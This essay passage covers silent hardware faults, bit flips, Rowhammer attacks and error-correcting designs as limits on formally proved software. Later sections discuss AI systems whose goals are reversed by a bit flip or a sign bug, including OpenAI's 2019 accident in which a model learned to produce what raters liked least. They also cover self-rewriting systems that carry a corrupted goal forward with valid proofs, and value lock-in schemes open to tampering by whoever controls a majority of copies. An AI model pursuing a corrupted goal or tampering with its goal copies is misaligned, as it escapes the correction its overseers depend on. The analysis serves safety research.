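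The rate rises with height because there is less air above to absorb the shower. During a strong solar storm in November 2025, SIDC reports, radiation experts estimated that memory in aircraft could have around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte, or over seven million FIT per Mb. Radiation was then nearly ten times its usual level, which would imply some 700,000 FIT per Mb on an ordinary flight. That figure doesn't fit the estimate from Google's servers, because there are only a few hundred times as many neutrons at cruising height as on the ground. The experts were probably thinking of a much more sensitive type of memory.

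### Processors that get sums wrong

Codes protect stored data, but they do not help if the processor calculates the wrong answer and then stores it. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported this fault in some of Google's processor cores, the units of a processor that can each run a program. The team called these cores "mercurial" because they usually worked properly and gave no warning when they failed, and it blamed small manufacturing defects. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines, and Facebook reported a similar rate.

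One of these cores encrypted data wrongly, and according to Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*, only the same core could decrypt the result. Its errors in encryption and decryption cancelled out, so it would have passed a round-trip test that encrypted a file, decrypted it on the same core and compared it with the original. The main theorem about lean-zip also concerns a round trip. Such a fault doesn't make the theorem false, but it does mean that a successful round trip on one machine is weak evidence that the machine follows the model.

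Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces some missing database rows to a faulty processor. One core computed 1.1⁵³ as 0, when the answer, rounded down, is 156. The program used such calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them. The system reported no error. The technical paper behind that article, *Silent data corruptions at scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes these faults from radiation strikes. It attributes the faults to timing errors, manufacturing variation and ageing, and reports that they were more frequent and more consistent than strikes.

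A consistent fault is in one way worse for a proved program than a random one. Running a calculation twice will usually expose an error caused by a cosmic ray, because a second strike in the same place is very unlikely, but a defective core may give the same wrong answer both times. The defect may also affect only one instruction, so whether a program fails can depend on which instructions the compiler chooses. Hochschild and colleagues, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2021), warn that small changes to code can therefore cause large shifts in reliability. Two versions of a program could both have valid proofs, yet only one might work on a given core.

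The fault rate has not obviously improved. *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog tianpan.co, reports that Meta later examined more than a million processors and found about one fault per thousand. At that rate, the cluster of 10,000 servers would contain about ten faulty processors, assuming one processor per server.

### Silent errors in training runs

Training a large AI model exposes thousands of processors to this risk for months. Each processor uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The processors then average their results and all apply the same change, so an error on one processor reaches every copy of the model.

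In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one for every 2,700 processors, the same order of magnitude as the rates for ordinary servers. The count includes only corruption that somebody noticed.

In 2025 Ma and colleagues studied the effects of the unnoticed errors by training language models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn as faulty and comparing the results with those from healthy machines. Most of the errors in individual steps were small, but the models still drifted towards different weights, and in some runs the model's measured error suddenly jumped. Training can tolerate many small errors because later steps correct for them, much as they correct for randomness in the data. A model trained on faulty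 machines can therefore perform well and still differ from the one its developers would otherwise have got.

The effect of a fault on a proof about a network depends on when the fault occurs. A verifier works on the finished weights, so a theorem about them is valid even if a faulty processor was used to produce them. If a bit in the weights flips after the verifier has finished, the theorem no longer applies to the altered network. Operators can detect a changed file by comparing its fingerprint (a short number calculated from the file) with one taken at the time of the proof, but this check would not catch a processor that multiplies the right weights incorrectly.

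### The Airbus recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, an entry by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive of American accident records, lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The crew landed at Tampa.

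On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It asked airlines to act at once. The fix was to replace or modify the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control pitch and roll, so that it no longer ran a recent version of its software. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change. The American regulator's rule, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimated three hours of work per aircraft.

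EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July, warns that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. The directive makes a weaker claim about the cause than Airbus does. It calls a computer malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

The case for a bit flip rests on ruling out other causes. Airbus tested various explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and, according to SIDC, ruled out everything except a particle strike. The Sun was probably not the source, since no solar proton storm was under way on 30 October, and SIDC considers a cosmic ray from farther away more plausible. The elimination is reliable only if Airbus considered every plausible cause. When a Qantas A330 also pitched down without a command in 2008,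 Australian investigators judged a particle strike extremely unlikely and blamed a limitation in the flight software together with faulty data from a sensor unit.

The aviation newsletter Visual Approach points out that nobody reported any A320 pitching down during the much stronger radiation of 11 to 13 November. This is weaker evidence against a bit flip than it looks. If the fault occurs on average once in three months of normal flying across the fleet, ten hours at ten times the normal radiation are equivalent to about four days of that flying. The chance of a second event during the storm would then have been about 5%.

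A computer's vulnerability to particles depends partly on its software. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners mostly rely on several channels doing the same calculation and outvoting one that goes wrong. Error-correcting memory also helps, but it does not protect the processor's registers and caches. Software can add protection, for instance by keeping spare copies of critical values. Daniels, who has worked on flight software, guesses that the new version added a function that the other channels did not cross-check. Airbus has not confirmed this, and the American investigation was still open in May 2026.

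If a bit flip was the cause, the old and new software could both meet the same specification on a machine whose bits never flip, so a proof about that machine would not have shown which version survives a flip. To show that, a proof would need a machine model that includes flips and a specification that states which ones the aircraft must survive.

### A type-safe program that breaks out

A flip can do more than spoil one number. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using memory errors to attack a virtual machine*, showed that it can destroy a security guarantee. A Java virtual machine runs programs from sources its user may not trust. It first checks that the program is type-safe, which means, for example, that the program never treats an ordinary number as the address of a piece of memory. A type-safe program can't reach data that the virtual machine has put off limits. Researchers can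 prove this with an argument by induction, whose central step is:

if the memory is well typed, it is still well typed after the program's next instruction

A cosmic ray can flip a bit between two instructions and leave well-typed memory badly typed. The step above remains true, but its condition no longer holds, so it implies nothing about what the program does from then on. The seL4 proof depends on its invariants in the same way, so a flip that breaks one puts the kernel in a state the theorem does not cover.

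Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed all the virtual machine's checks but was designed to exploit almost any bit flip in its memory. On virtual machines from Sun and IBM, a single flipped bit in the program's data let it take complete control about 70% of the time. They warned that the attack would also work against other systems that check a program before running it, including the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Such a program could come with a valid proof of its good behaviour, because it would behave well on the ideal machine that the proof assumes.

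Natural bit flips are rare. At one FIT per Mb, a program that fills one gigabyte of uncorrected memory would be hit about once in 14 years. If each flip had a 70% chance of success, the program would take control after about 20 years on average. An attacker who could run it on 10,000 such machines would expect the first success within a day. The attack is most practical when the attacker has physical possession of the device and can induce the faults, as with a smart card. Govindavajhala and Appel also say that straightforward defences exist.

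Proof checkers run on the same kind of hardware. At the same error rate, if Lean's official kernel used 16 gigabytes of uncorrected memory during its 34-minute check of Mathlib, the chance of a random bit flip in that memory would be about 1 in 13,500. Very few of those flips would make the kernel accept a false proof, and checking the proof again on another machine would almost certainly expose the mistake. Still, the hardware adds a little risk with every step, which slightly qualifies Yudkowsky's claim about long proofs.

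### Attackers who flip bits from a distance

In 2014 Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in memory it isn't permitted to change, so an attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. Memory cells are packed so closely that repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. This effect, now known as Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

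Manufacturers added defences, and researchers kept getting past them. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the modules it tested from SK Hynix, a leading manufacturer, although these used the current DDR5 standard and had built-in protection. The team took full control of an ordinary desktop computer in under two minutes. In the same year researchers at the University of Toronto used the attack on the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. A single flip in a neural network's weights cut its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. In 2026 further attacks on graphics memory took over the computer that the graphics processor was attached to.

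seL4 has a theorem that one program cannot change another's data without permission. The theorem assumes that using one row of memory has no effect on the next. A Rowhammer attack violates this assumption, so a program can change another's data by using only its own memory, even when the kernel enforces every rule correctly. Engineers could in principle add the electrical behaviour of memory chips to the model and prove which patterns of use are harmless, but they would need details that manufacturers rarely publish and that vary from chip to chip.

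| | Random strike | Defective or worn hardware | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Neutron in a memory cell | Mercurial core | Rowhammer |
| Does the fault repeat? | Very rarely in the same place | Often, for the same calculation | As often as the attacker can cause it |
| What determines where it strikes? | Chance | The defect | The attacker, within limits |
| Is an average rate useful? | Yes | Across a fleet, but not for one machine | No |

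The last row limits what anyone can conclude from a FIT rate. An engineer may correctly calculate that a particular bit will flip by chance once in billions of years, but that calculation doesn't cover someone who can target the bit deliberately.

### A goal with its sign reversed

In a well-known thought experiment in AI safety, an AI system scores every possible action by how much good it would do, and takes the action with the highest score. A cosmic ray then flips one bit, which reverses the sign of every score, so the system chooses the action that does the most harm. Because it still understands the world and plans as well as before, it is far more dangerous than a system that has broken down.

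One bit can have this effect only if the whole goal depends on a single point in the computation. For example, a program might multiply every score by a stored constant, 1, before comparing the scores. In the 32-bit floating-point format, this constant has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Flipping each bit in turn gives the following results.

| Bit that flips | New value of the constant | Effect on the choice of action |
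|---|---|---|
| Sign | −1 | Reversed |
| Highest exponent bit | Infinity | Scores become useless |
| Any of the other 7 exponent bits | Between 2⁻⁶⁴ and 0.5 | None |
| Any of the 23 fraction bits | Between 1.0000001 and 1.5 | None |

Of the 32 flips, only the one in the sign bit causes the disaster. Thirty others shrink or stretch all the scores together and leave their order unchanged. The remaining flip makes the scores useless, and the system probably stops or behaves erratically.

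A single flipped bit can also reverse a decision in program code. On the processors in most desktop computers, the instruction "jump if less than or equal" differs by one bit from "jump if greater". A program looking for the best action might keep the best score so far and skip any action that does not beat it. After the flip, it skips the actions that do beat it. If the best score was initially set to that of the first action on the list, the program ends up choosing the worst action. If it was initially set to minus infinity, the program skips every action and chooses nothing. Whether the fault is catastrophic or harmless can therefore depend on a minor choice of programming style.

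Most flips elsewhere have no effect, because they land in unused memory, in a value that the program overwrites before reading it, or in the last digit of a number where that digit makes no difference. Others cause a crash. For instance, a flip in the upper part of a memory address usually makes it point to memory that does not exist, and the operating system then stops the program.

At one FIT per Mb, a particular bit of uncorrected memory flips about once in 120 billion years. If a million copies of the system were running, each with 1,000 bits that could reverse its goal, one of those bits would flip about every 120 years. Designers can make this much rarer by reducing the number of such bits and protecting those that remain. A defective processor that gets a sign wrong, or an attacker who tries to reverse the goal, is therefore a more realistic threat than a cosmic ray.

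Today's AI systems are mostly neural networks, which seem to have no such bit. A network's aims, if it has any, depend on a huge number of weights together. Reversing the sign of one weight changes one contribution among thousands. Flipping the highest exponent bit can do much more. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, it turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655, which may outweigh everything else the network calculates. This fits the Toronto result, in which one flip left the network almost unable to recognise anything. That network lost its competence, whereas the thought experiment requires a system that stays competent.

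Training is more exposed, because there the goal does pass through a single number, the reward. OpenAI described such an accident in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model on people's ratings, and a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same mistake also reversed a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while learning to produce what the raters liked least, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the result when it had finished.

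The accident makes the thought experiment harder to dismiss, because a competent system did end up with a reversed goal. But the fault was in the program, and a proof that the program met its specification could have prevented it. For a hardware fault to have the same result, a bit flip would have to hit a stored value that the program keeps using throughout training, and in this case it would have had to reverse two signs.

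It is easier to prove that no rewrite alters an AI system's goals if the goals sit in one labelled part, but in that kind of design a single bit flip might reverse them. The labelled part is, however, small enough to protect heavily, which is hard to do for a goal spread over a trillion weights.

### How a flip outlives the hardware it struck

Soft errors normally disappear when someone restarts the damaged program, because the computer loads a clean copy from storage. A system that rewrites itself can lose this protection, because it may use a damaged value to build its next version and then save that version as the copy to load on restart. Error-correcting codes don't help at this stage, because they preserve whatever value the system stores, even if it is wrong.

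Proof may not help either. Suppose a system rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each version must prove that the next will pursue the same goal. In version 500, the flip reverses the sign of the goal in memory. Version 500 uses that stored goal as its specification, so it writes a version 501 that pursues the reversed goal. The proof checker accepts the proof because version 501 does meet the specification. Every later version inherits the reversed goal, with a valid proof that its goal matches the previous version's.

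A fixed reference copy stops an error in the specification from passing from one version to the next. If the original specification is in storage that the system cannot write to, and the checker compares each new version with that copy instead of with the previous version, then version 501 fails the check. The check should run on a different computer from the one that wrote the new version, because a defective processor might make the same mistake in both jobs. People would also need a way to correct the original if they find it was wrong, and anyone who can use that method can also change the goal.

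## How error correction makes a reliable machine from unreliable parts

A reference copy of an AI system's goal is useful only if it stays intact, but the bits in the hardware that stores it sometimes flip. Engineers therefore store or compute more than they strictly need, so that the machine can recover the right result when a part fails. This adds little overhead for storage and much more for computation.

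### Finding the bit that flipped

In the late 1940s, two computers from Bell Telephone Laboratories had 8,900 relays between them, and two or three relays failed each day. The machines detected these failures, but the computation often stopped, sometimes at night or over a weekend when no operator was there. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) presented a code that also locates the error, so that the machine can correct it and continue.

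The code stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and three check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even.

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The groups come from writing each position as a sum of 1, 2 and 4. Position 5 is 4 + 1, so it belongs to the groups of check bits 4 and 1. No two positions belong to the same combination of groups, so the combination of failed checks identifies the flipped bit.

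For example, the data word 1100 (12 in binary) puts 1s in positions 3 and 5 and 0s in positions 6 and 7. Group 1 already has two 1s, so check bit 1 is 0. Groups 2 and 4 have one each, so check bits 2 and 4 are both 1. The memory stores 0111100.

Now a particle flips the fifth bit, leaving 0111000. Groups 1 and 4 each contain a single 1, so their checks fail. Group 2 still has two 1s and passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 1 + 4 = 5, which engineers call the syndrome. The memory flips position 5 back and recovers the 12. It can repair a flipped check bit in the same way, because only that bit's own check fails.

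### Two flips in one word

Suppose bits 5 and 6 both flip, which leaves 0111010. Groups 1 and 2 now have an odd number of 1s, while group 4 has two and passes. The syndrome is 1 + 2 = 3, so the memory flips bit 3, which was correct, and adds a third wrong bit to the two that the particles caused. The result, 0101010, is the valid code word for 2, so the memory returns 2 instead of the stored 12 without signaling an error.

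Hamming added an eighth bit so that the memory could distinguish one flip from two. The bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. For 0111100, which has four 1s, it is 0. One flip makes the total odd, and a second makes it even again.

| Number of 1s in all eight bits | Syndrome | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Nothing |
| Odd | 1 to 7 | Repairs that position |
| Odd | 0 | Repairs the eighth bit |
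| Even | 1 to 7 | Reports a double error |

After the double flip above, the total is even but the syndrome is 3, so the memory reports an error instead of changing position 3. The code still fails after three flips, because they make the total odd and look like a single error.

The number of check bits grows slowly with the size of the word. With m data bits and k check bits, the syndrome needs a separate value for every position and one more for "no error", so

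2ᵏ ≥ m + k + 1

Correcting a single error in 64 data bits takes seven check bits, because six can distinguish only 2⁶ = 64 cases, which is too few. An eighth check bit, to detect double errors, brings the word to 72 bits. The same protection doubles the size of a four-bit word but adds only 12.5% to a 64-bit one. Error-correcting memory commonly uses 72-bit words.

### How often to check a memory

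If a word goes unread for a long time, a second bit in it may flip before the memory has repaired the first. Memory systems therefore read every word at regular intervals and write back the repaired version, which engineers call scrubbing. Gács (1986) states the general rule that stored information decays and needs active maintenance.

Let λ be the rate at which each bit flips per hour, and T the number of hours between checks. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance that a particular bit flips between two checks, and the chance that two particular bits both flip is (λT)². A 72-bit word contains 72 × 71/2 = 2,556 pairs of bits, so

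chance of two flips in a word ≈ 2,556(λT)²

Halving T reduces this chance to a quarter but doubles the number of intervals in a year, so the number of double flips per year falls by half. The table uses the highest rate that SIDC reported for aircraft in a solar storm, 60 flips an hour in each gigabyte, and assumes that it stays constant.

| Time between checks | Chance of two flips in a given word | Average wait for a double flip in one gigabyte |
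|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 104 days |
| 12 hours | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 207 days |
| 1 hour | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 years |
| 1 minute | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 410 years |

The formula gives a far lower error rate than real machines have. At one FIT per Mb and with daily checks, the cluster of 10,000 servers would have a double flip about once in 400 million years. Yet 1.3% of Google's machines had an uncorrectable error each year, which would be 130 machines in a cluster of that size.

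The formula assumes that flips are independent, and a defective memory module violates that assumption. Suppose one bit in a word is stuck at the wrong value. The code corrects it each time the word is read, but a flip in any of the other 71 bits makes a double error. The chance of this between two checks is 71λT, which for daily checks at one FIT per Mb is about a trillion times the chance for a healthy word. More frequent checks don't help, because halving T halves the chance per interval but doubles the number of intervals, so the yearly total stays the same. So the operator has to replace the module. An attacker using Rowhammer may also be able to flip several bits in one word.

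### Three copies and a vote

Error-correcting codes protect only stored data, so calculations need a different protection. The simplest is to run each calculation on three processors and take the majority answer.

Suppose each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, with probability p³. Together these come to

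3p² − 2p³

With p = 10⁻⁴, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times lower than the failure probability of one copy. The formula slightly overestimates the chance of a wrong answer when answers are longer than one bit, because two faulty copies may give different wrong answers. The voter then finds no majority and can at least report the failure.

But the voter is also hardware. If it fails with probability q, the whole arrangement fails with probability of about q + 3p².

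| Voter's failure probability, q | Whole arrangement, with p = 10⁻⁴ | Share of failures due to the voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | None |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 77% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 97% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0003 × 10⁻⁴ | Nearly all |

In the bottom row, the voter is as unreliable as each processor, and the three-processor system is slightly less reliable than a single processor. Adding more processors would not help. A voter is much simpler than a processor, so q can be far smaller than p, but the system's failure probability still cannot fall below q.

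### Voters for the voters

A machine whose answer comes out of a single component can't be more reliable than that component. The mathematician John von Neumann pointed out this limit in his 1952 lectures at the California Institute of Technology, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

He began by copying the voters as well. Each of the three copies in the next stage of the calculation gets a voter of its own. A faulty voter then spoils the input of only one copy, and the next round of votes can remove the error. Let η be the chance that a line carries the wrong value before a vote, and ε the chance that a voter fails. After the vote the chance becomes

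η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The same formula applies to every later round. The table shows its results for a high initial error rate with reliable voters, and for a low initial error rate with unreliable ones.

| Round | Error when ε = 1% | Error when ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 33% |

If each voter fails with a probability ε below 1/6, the error rate falls until it is close to ε and stays there, however long the calculation runs. Above 1/6, it climbs towards 50%, at which point the output is no better than a random guess. A real circuit also has to compute things between votes, which adds more errors. For a full circuit built this way, von Neumann could only prove that errors don't build up if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time.

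This method is impractical because each stage needs three copies of everything before it. A calculation 160 steps deep needs about 3¹⁶⁰ (2 × 10⁷⁶) times as many parts, and the error on the final line is still no lower than ε.

Von Neumann's better design, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. If at least 93% of them carry a 1, the bundle represents 1, and if at most 7% do, it represents 0. Anything in between counts as a failure. Each logic gate becomes N gates, each taking one wire from each incoming bundle. Errors build up as the bundles pass through these gates, so a second set of components corrects errors in each bundle by shuffling the wires and then comparing them in small groups.

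Majority voters can do this cleaning. Suppose 7% of the wires in a bundle are wrong, and each of N voters outputs the majority value of three wires chosen at random. By the formula above, about 1.9% of the outputs will be wrong, even if one voter in 200 fails. The whole bundle carries the answer, so no single voter determines it.

Von Neumann did the full calculation for gates that output 0 only when both inputs are 1. He found that as long as each gate fails less than about 1.07% of the time, a designer can make the failure probability of each operation as small as desired by enlarging the bundles. The next table gives the figures a later editor recalculated from his formula for gates that fail once in 200 operations.

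| Wires in each bundle | Chance that an operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

With bundles of N wires, each original gate becomes 3N gates, N to compute and 2N to correct errors. In one of von Neumann's examples, a computer has 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, and must run for eight hours between errors. The tubes act a total of 14 trillion times in that period, so the computer needs bundles of about 14,000 wires. Von Neumann called this impractical with the technology of the day. The failure probability falls exponentially with N, though, so squaring the number of operations only about doubles the bundle size needed.

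The last component still limits reliability to some extent, because something eventually has to act on the answer. On an aircraft, designers could connect several motors to the same control surface, so that one motor that receives a wrong command can't overpower the others.

The theorem also depends on its model of failure. Von Neumann assumed that every component fails independently and with the same constant probability, though he called the constant probability unrealistic. He also noted that without the shuffling, a machine that feeds its output back to its input might preserve its own errors. Copies of one program have a worse problem because they share every bug. If the midpoint formula overflows, all three processors get the same wrong result, and voting can't detect it. Proof can remove the shared bug but can't stop a neutron from corrupting one processor, which voting can correct,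 so a design that must almost never fail needs both.

### When a faulty unit gives different answers

Voting also depends on every computer counting the same votes. Suppose three flight computers, A, B and C, must decide whether to climb. A votes yes, B votes no, and C is faulty and sends "yes" to A and "no" to B. A counts two votes to one for climbing and B counts two to one against, so they give opposite commands even though both are working correctly.

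Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after the allegory in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In it, generals have to agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who tell different colleagues different things. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* reports that such faults have disrupted systems in service, including the space shuttle several times. It attributes these disruptions mainly to poorly designed fault handling rather than to the physical events that triggered them.

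When one of three units may be faulty, the computers cannot ensure agreement by comparing the values they received. Suppose a sensor sends a reading to computers A and B, which then send each other the value they received. A gets a 1 from the sensor, but B reports a 0. Either B or the sensor is faulty, and A cannot tell which. If B is faulty, A should use the 1, so A must always use the value it gets from the sensor. By the same reasoning, B must always use the value it gets from the sensor. But if the sensor is faulty and sends a 1 to A and a 0 to B, the two computers use different values.

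A fourth unit solves the problem. The sensor sends its reading to A, B and C. Each passes the reading to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds.

- If the sensor is faulty and sends x, y and z, all three computers end up with x, y and z, so they reach the same result.
- If C is faulty, A has the true reading from the sensor and again from B, so C's message can't change the majority. The same holds for B.

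In general, surviving m Byzantine faults takes at least 3m + 1 units. The proof reduces every case to the case of three. If six units could survive two faults, three computers could survive one by each simulating two of the units, since one faulty computer would amount to two faulty units. But three computers cannot survive a fault, so six units cannot survive two. Lamport and colleagues show that requiring only approximate agreement does not lower the minimum. Signed messages remove this limit, provided nobody can forge them. B can then no longer misreport the sensor's reading, and if the sensor signs two different readings, the conflicting signatures show that it is faulty.

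Designing a system for the worst kind of fault can waste equipment when the faults are milder. *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, 1995) compares the faults a five-computer system could survive.

| Kind of fault | What the faulty computer does | Faults that five computers could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Sends something that every receiver can recognise as wrong | 4 |
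| Symmetric | Sends the same wrong value to everybody | 2 |
| Byzantine | Sends different values to different receivers | 1 |

A standard Byzantine algorithm treats every fault as the worst kind, so it is guaranteed to survive only one fault, whatever its kind. Hybrid algorithms try to do as well as possible against each mixture of fault types, but they are harder to get right.

### Machine-checked proofs for flight control

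The machinery that manages the redundant parts is itself a source of error. Owre and colleagues note that it can take up half the software in a flight-control system and, if imperfect, can become the main cause of failure. Lamport and colleagues had earlier warned that informal reasoning is especially error-prone for such algorithms. In 1989 NASA began a programme to check these designs by machine.

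The architecture uses several computers with separate processors. They keep their clocks roughly in step, exchange sensor readings by an algorithm that tolerates Byzantine faults, run the same tasks on the same data, and vote on the commands. Most faults are temporary, often caused by cosmic rays, but they leave corrupted data. So the computers also periodically vote on parts of their internal memory and overwrite their copies with the majority version. After a temporary fault, a computer gradually recovers and can vote usefully again.

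The central theorem is that the group behaves, from the outside, exactly like one processor that never fails. Proofs that assume an ideal machine can therefore apply to hardware with faults. If someone proves a flight program correct on a fault-free processor, and the replicated system refines that processor, then the program's theorem also holds on the replicated system.

Rick Butler and Ben Di Vito at NASA extended the argument through six levels, from the ideal processor down to how each computer schedules tasks, manages memory and sends messages. Checking the resulting 781 proofs took about four hours on a workstation of the time.

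The theorem requires that the clocks stay synchronised, that the computers agree on their sensor inputs, and that a damaged task does not spoil another task's data. It also depends on a fault hypothesis, a stated assumption about which faults the design must survive and how many at once. Seven computers can survive two simultaneous Byzantine faults. Five are enough if the system can remove the first faulty computer before the second fault occurs, but removing it adds complexity and may introduce design errors.

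Proof checkers exposed many errors in published proofs and algorithms. In the paper on one clock algorithm, the main proof was flawed, as were the proofs or statements of all but one of the supporting lemmas, though the algorithm was sound. Owre and colleagues designed a replacement for a published hybrid-fault algorithm that was flawed. Their replacement was also wrong, even though the checker had accepted their proof.

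The mistake was in an axiom about the voter. The axiom made the voter ignore every value from a damaged computer, including values that looked fine on arrival, when it should have ignored only those that arrived visibly damaged. No real voter could do this, because it would have to know which computers were faulty. The team called it an "omniscient" voter. Assuming such a voter made it possible to prove a broken algorithm correct, even though the algorithm could not be built. A colleague, Pat Lincoln, noticed the problem after a couple of days. For the next version, the team wrote an actual voting program and proved that it satisfied the axioms, which would have been impossible for the omniscient voter.

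Identical processors can also share a design error, which voting can't catch. In a related project, the team and the avionics company Collins wrote a formal specification of a commercial aircraft processor. Writing it exposed two unknown errors in the processor's microcode, the built-in program that carries out its instructions. Later proofs found two more that Collins had left in as a test, including one that had got into an early version of the chip. Setting up the method and verifying 11 of the 209 instructions took about three person-years.

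### Keeping an AI's goals for a billion years

Error correction could also preserve an AI system's goals. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once AGI exists, an institution could store detailed values without losing any information and have AI systems pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. They do not claim that this is likely.

The arithmetic for storage supports them. Suppose the goal takes up one terabyte, perhaps as the weights of a neural network. Its owners keep several copies in different places, compare them once a year, and restore each bit to its majority value. At one FIT per Mb, each bit in each copy has a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² of flipping in a year.

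| Copies | Expected number of wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 2 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 7 | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |

Adding two more copies improves the result by a factor of tens of billions. More efficient codes would need less space. For computation, *AGI and Lock-in* relies on von Neumann's result and later work, which show that the extra hardware per operation needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

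As before, the figures cover only independent faults. An earthquake can destroy every bit in a building at once, so the copies have to be far apart, and the owners have to replace any they lose. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information. Deliberate action is the more troubling of the two, because anyone who can write to a majority of the copies can change the goal, and the yearly comparison will then spread the change to the rest.

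Preserving the bits also does not guarantee that the system will keep acting on them in the same way. An AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning changes it. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as people's seem to be, correctly processing new information might change them without any hardware fault. A system told to protect a religion or a democracy may also come to understand those concepts differently, even if every bit of the instruction stays the same.

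Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system to judge hard cases, reset ordinary systems often, and have less experienced systems supervise those that have learned more. They also suggest putting decisions to a vote among many AI systems with slightly different histories. Voting removes drift that is effectively random, for the same reason that it removes random errors in processors. It doesn't protect against an argument that persuades every copy, just as it doesn't correct a bug that all the processors share. The institution could shield its systems from such arguments, but it would have to give up some of its philosophy, and some of the arguments might be right.

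None of these methods affects whether the original goal was a good one. If a programmer stored the goal with the wrong sign and a cosmic ray flipped it to the right one, error correction would restore the wrong sign.

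## From a theorem to a probability of failure

Error correction makes failures rarer but can't rule them out. A theorem about a fault-tolerant design therefore shows that the design meets its specification if the fault hypothesis holds. To decide how far to trust the real machine, engineers have to turn that conditional guarantee into a probability of failure.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that all of the following are true:

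- Every fault that strikes the machine falls within the fault hypothesis.
- Apart from those faults, the machine behaves as the machine model describes, at least in every respect that matters to the theorem.
- The proof is sound.

The theorem then applies, and the system meets its specification. So if the system ever fails its specification, at least one of these statements must be false. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

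P(failure) ≤ P(fault hypothesis broken) + P(machine model wrong) + P(proof unsound)

Unproved software that the theorem relies on, such as seL4's start-up code, counts here as part of the machine model. The bound covers only violations of the written specification, so a bound on the chance of harm must add the chance that the specification leaves out something important.

The sum is an upper limit whether or not the events are independent, because any overlap between them lowers the chance that at least one happens. If one event has a probability of 2% and another 3%, that chance is 5% if they never happen together and 3% if the less likely one happens only alongside the other.

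The independence assumption matters again when engineers estimate the hardware term. For example, if three voting processors each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, the system's failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁸ only if they fail independently. Without that assumption, the best general bound is one and a half times the failure probability of a single processor, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 5,000 times higher. Almost all the benefit of the extra processors therefore depends on the assumption that faults are independent, which no proof about the voting program can establish.

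### A budget for ten years

Suppose a controller has to run for ten years, or 87,600 hours. Its engineers calculate that faults its error correction can't fix occur at a rate of 10⁻¹² per hour. They put the chance that the machine model is wrong at one in 10,000, and the chance that the proof is unsound at one in a million.

| Source of failure | Chance over ten years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
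| Faults beyond correction | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% |
| Wrong machine model | 10⁻⁴ | 98.9% |
| Unsound proof | 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| Total | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

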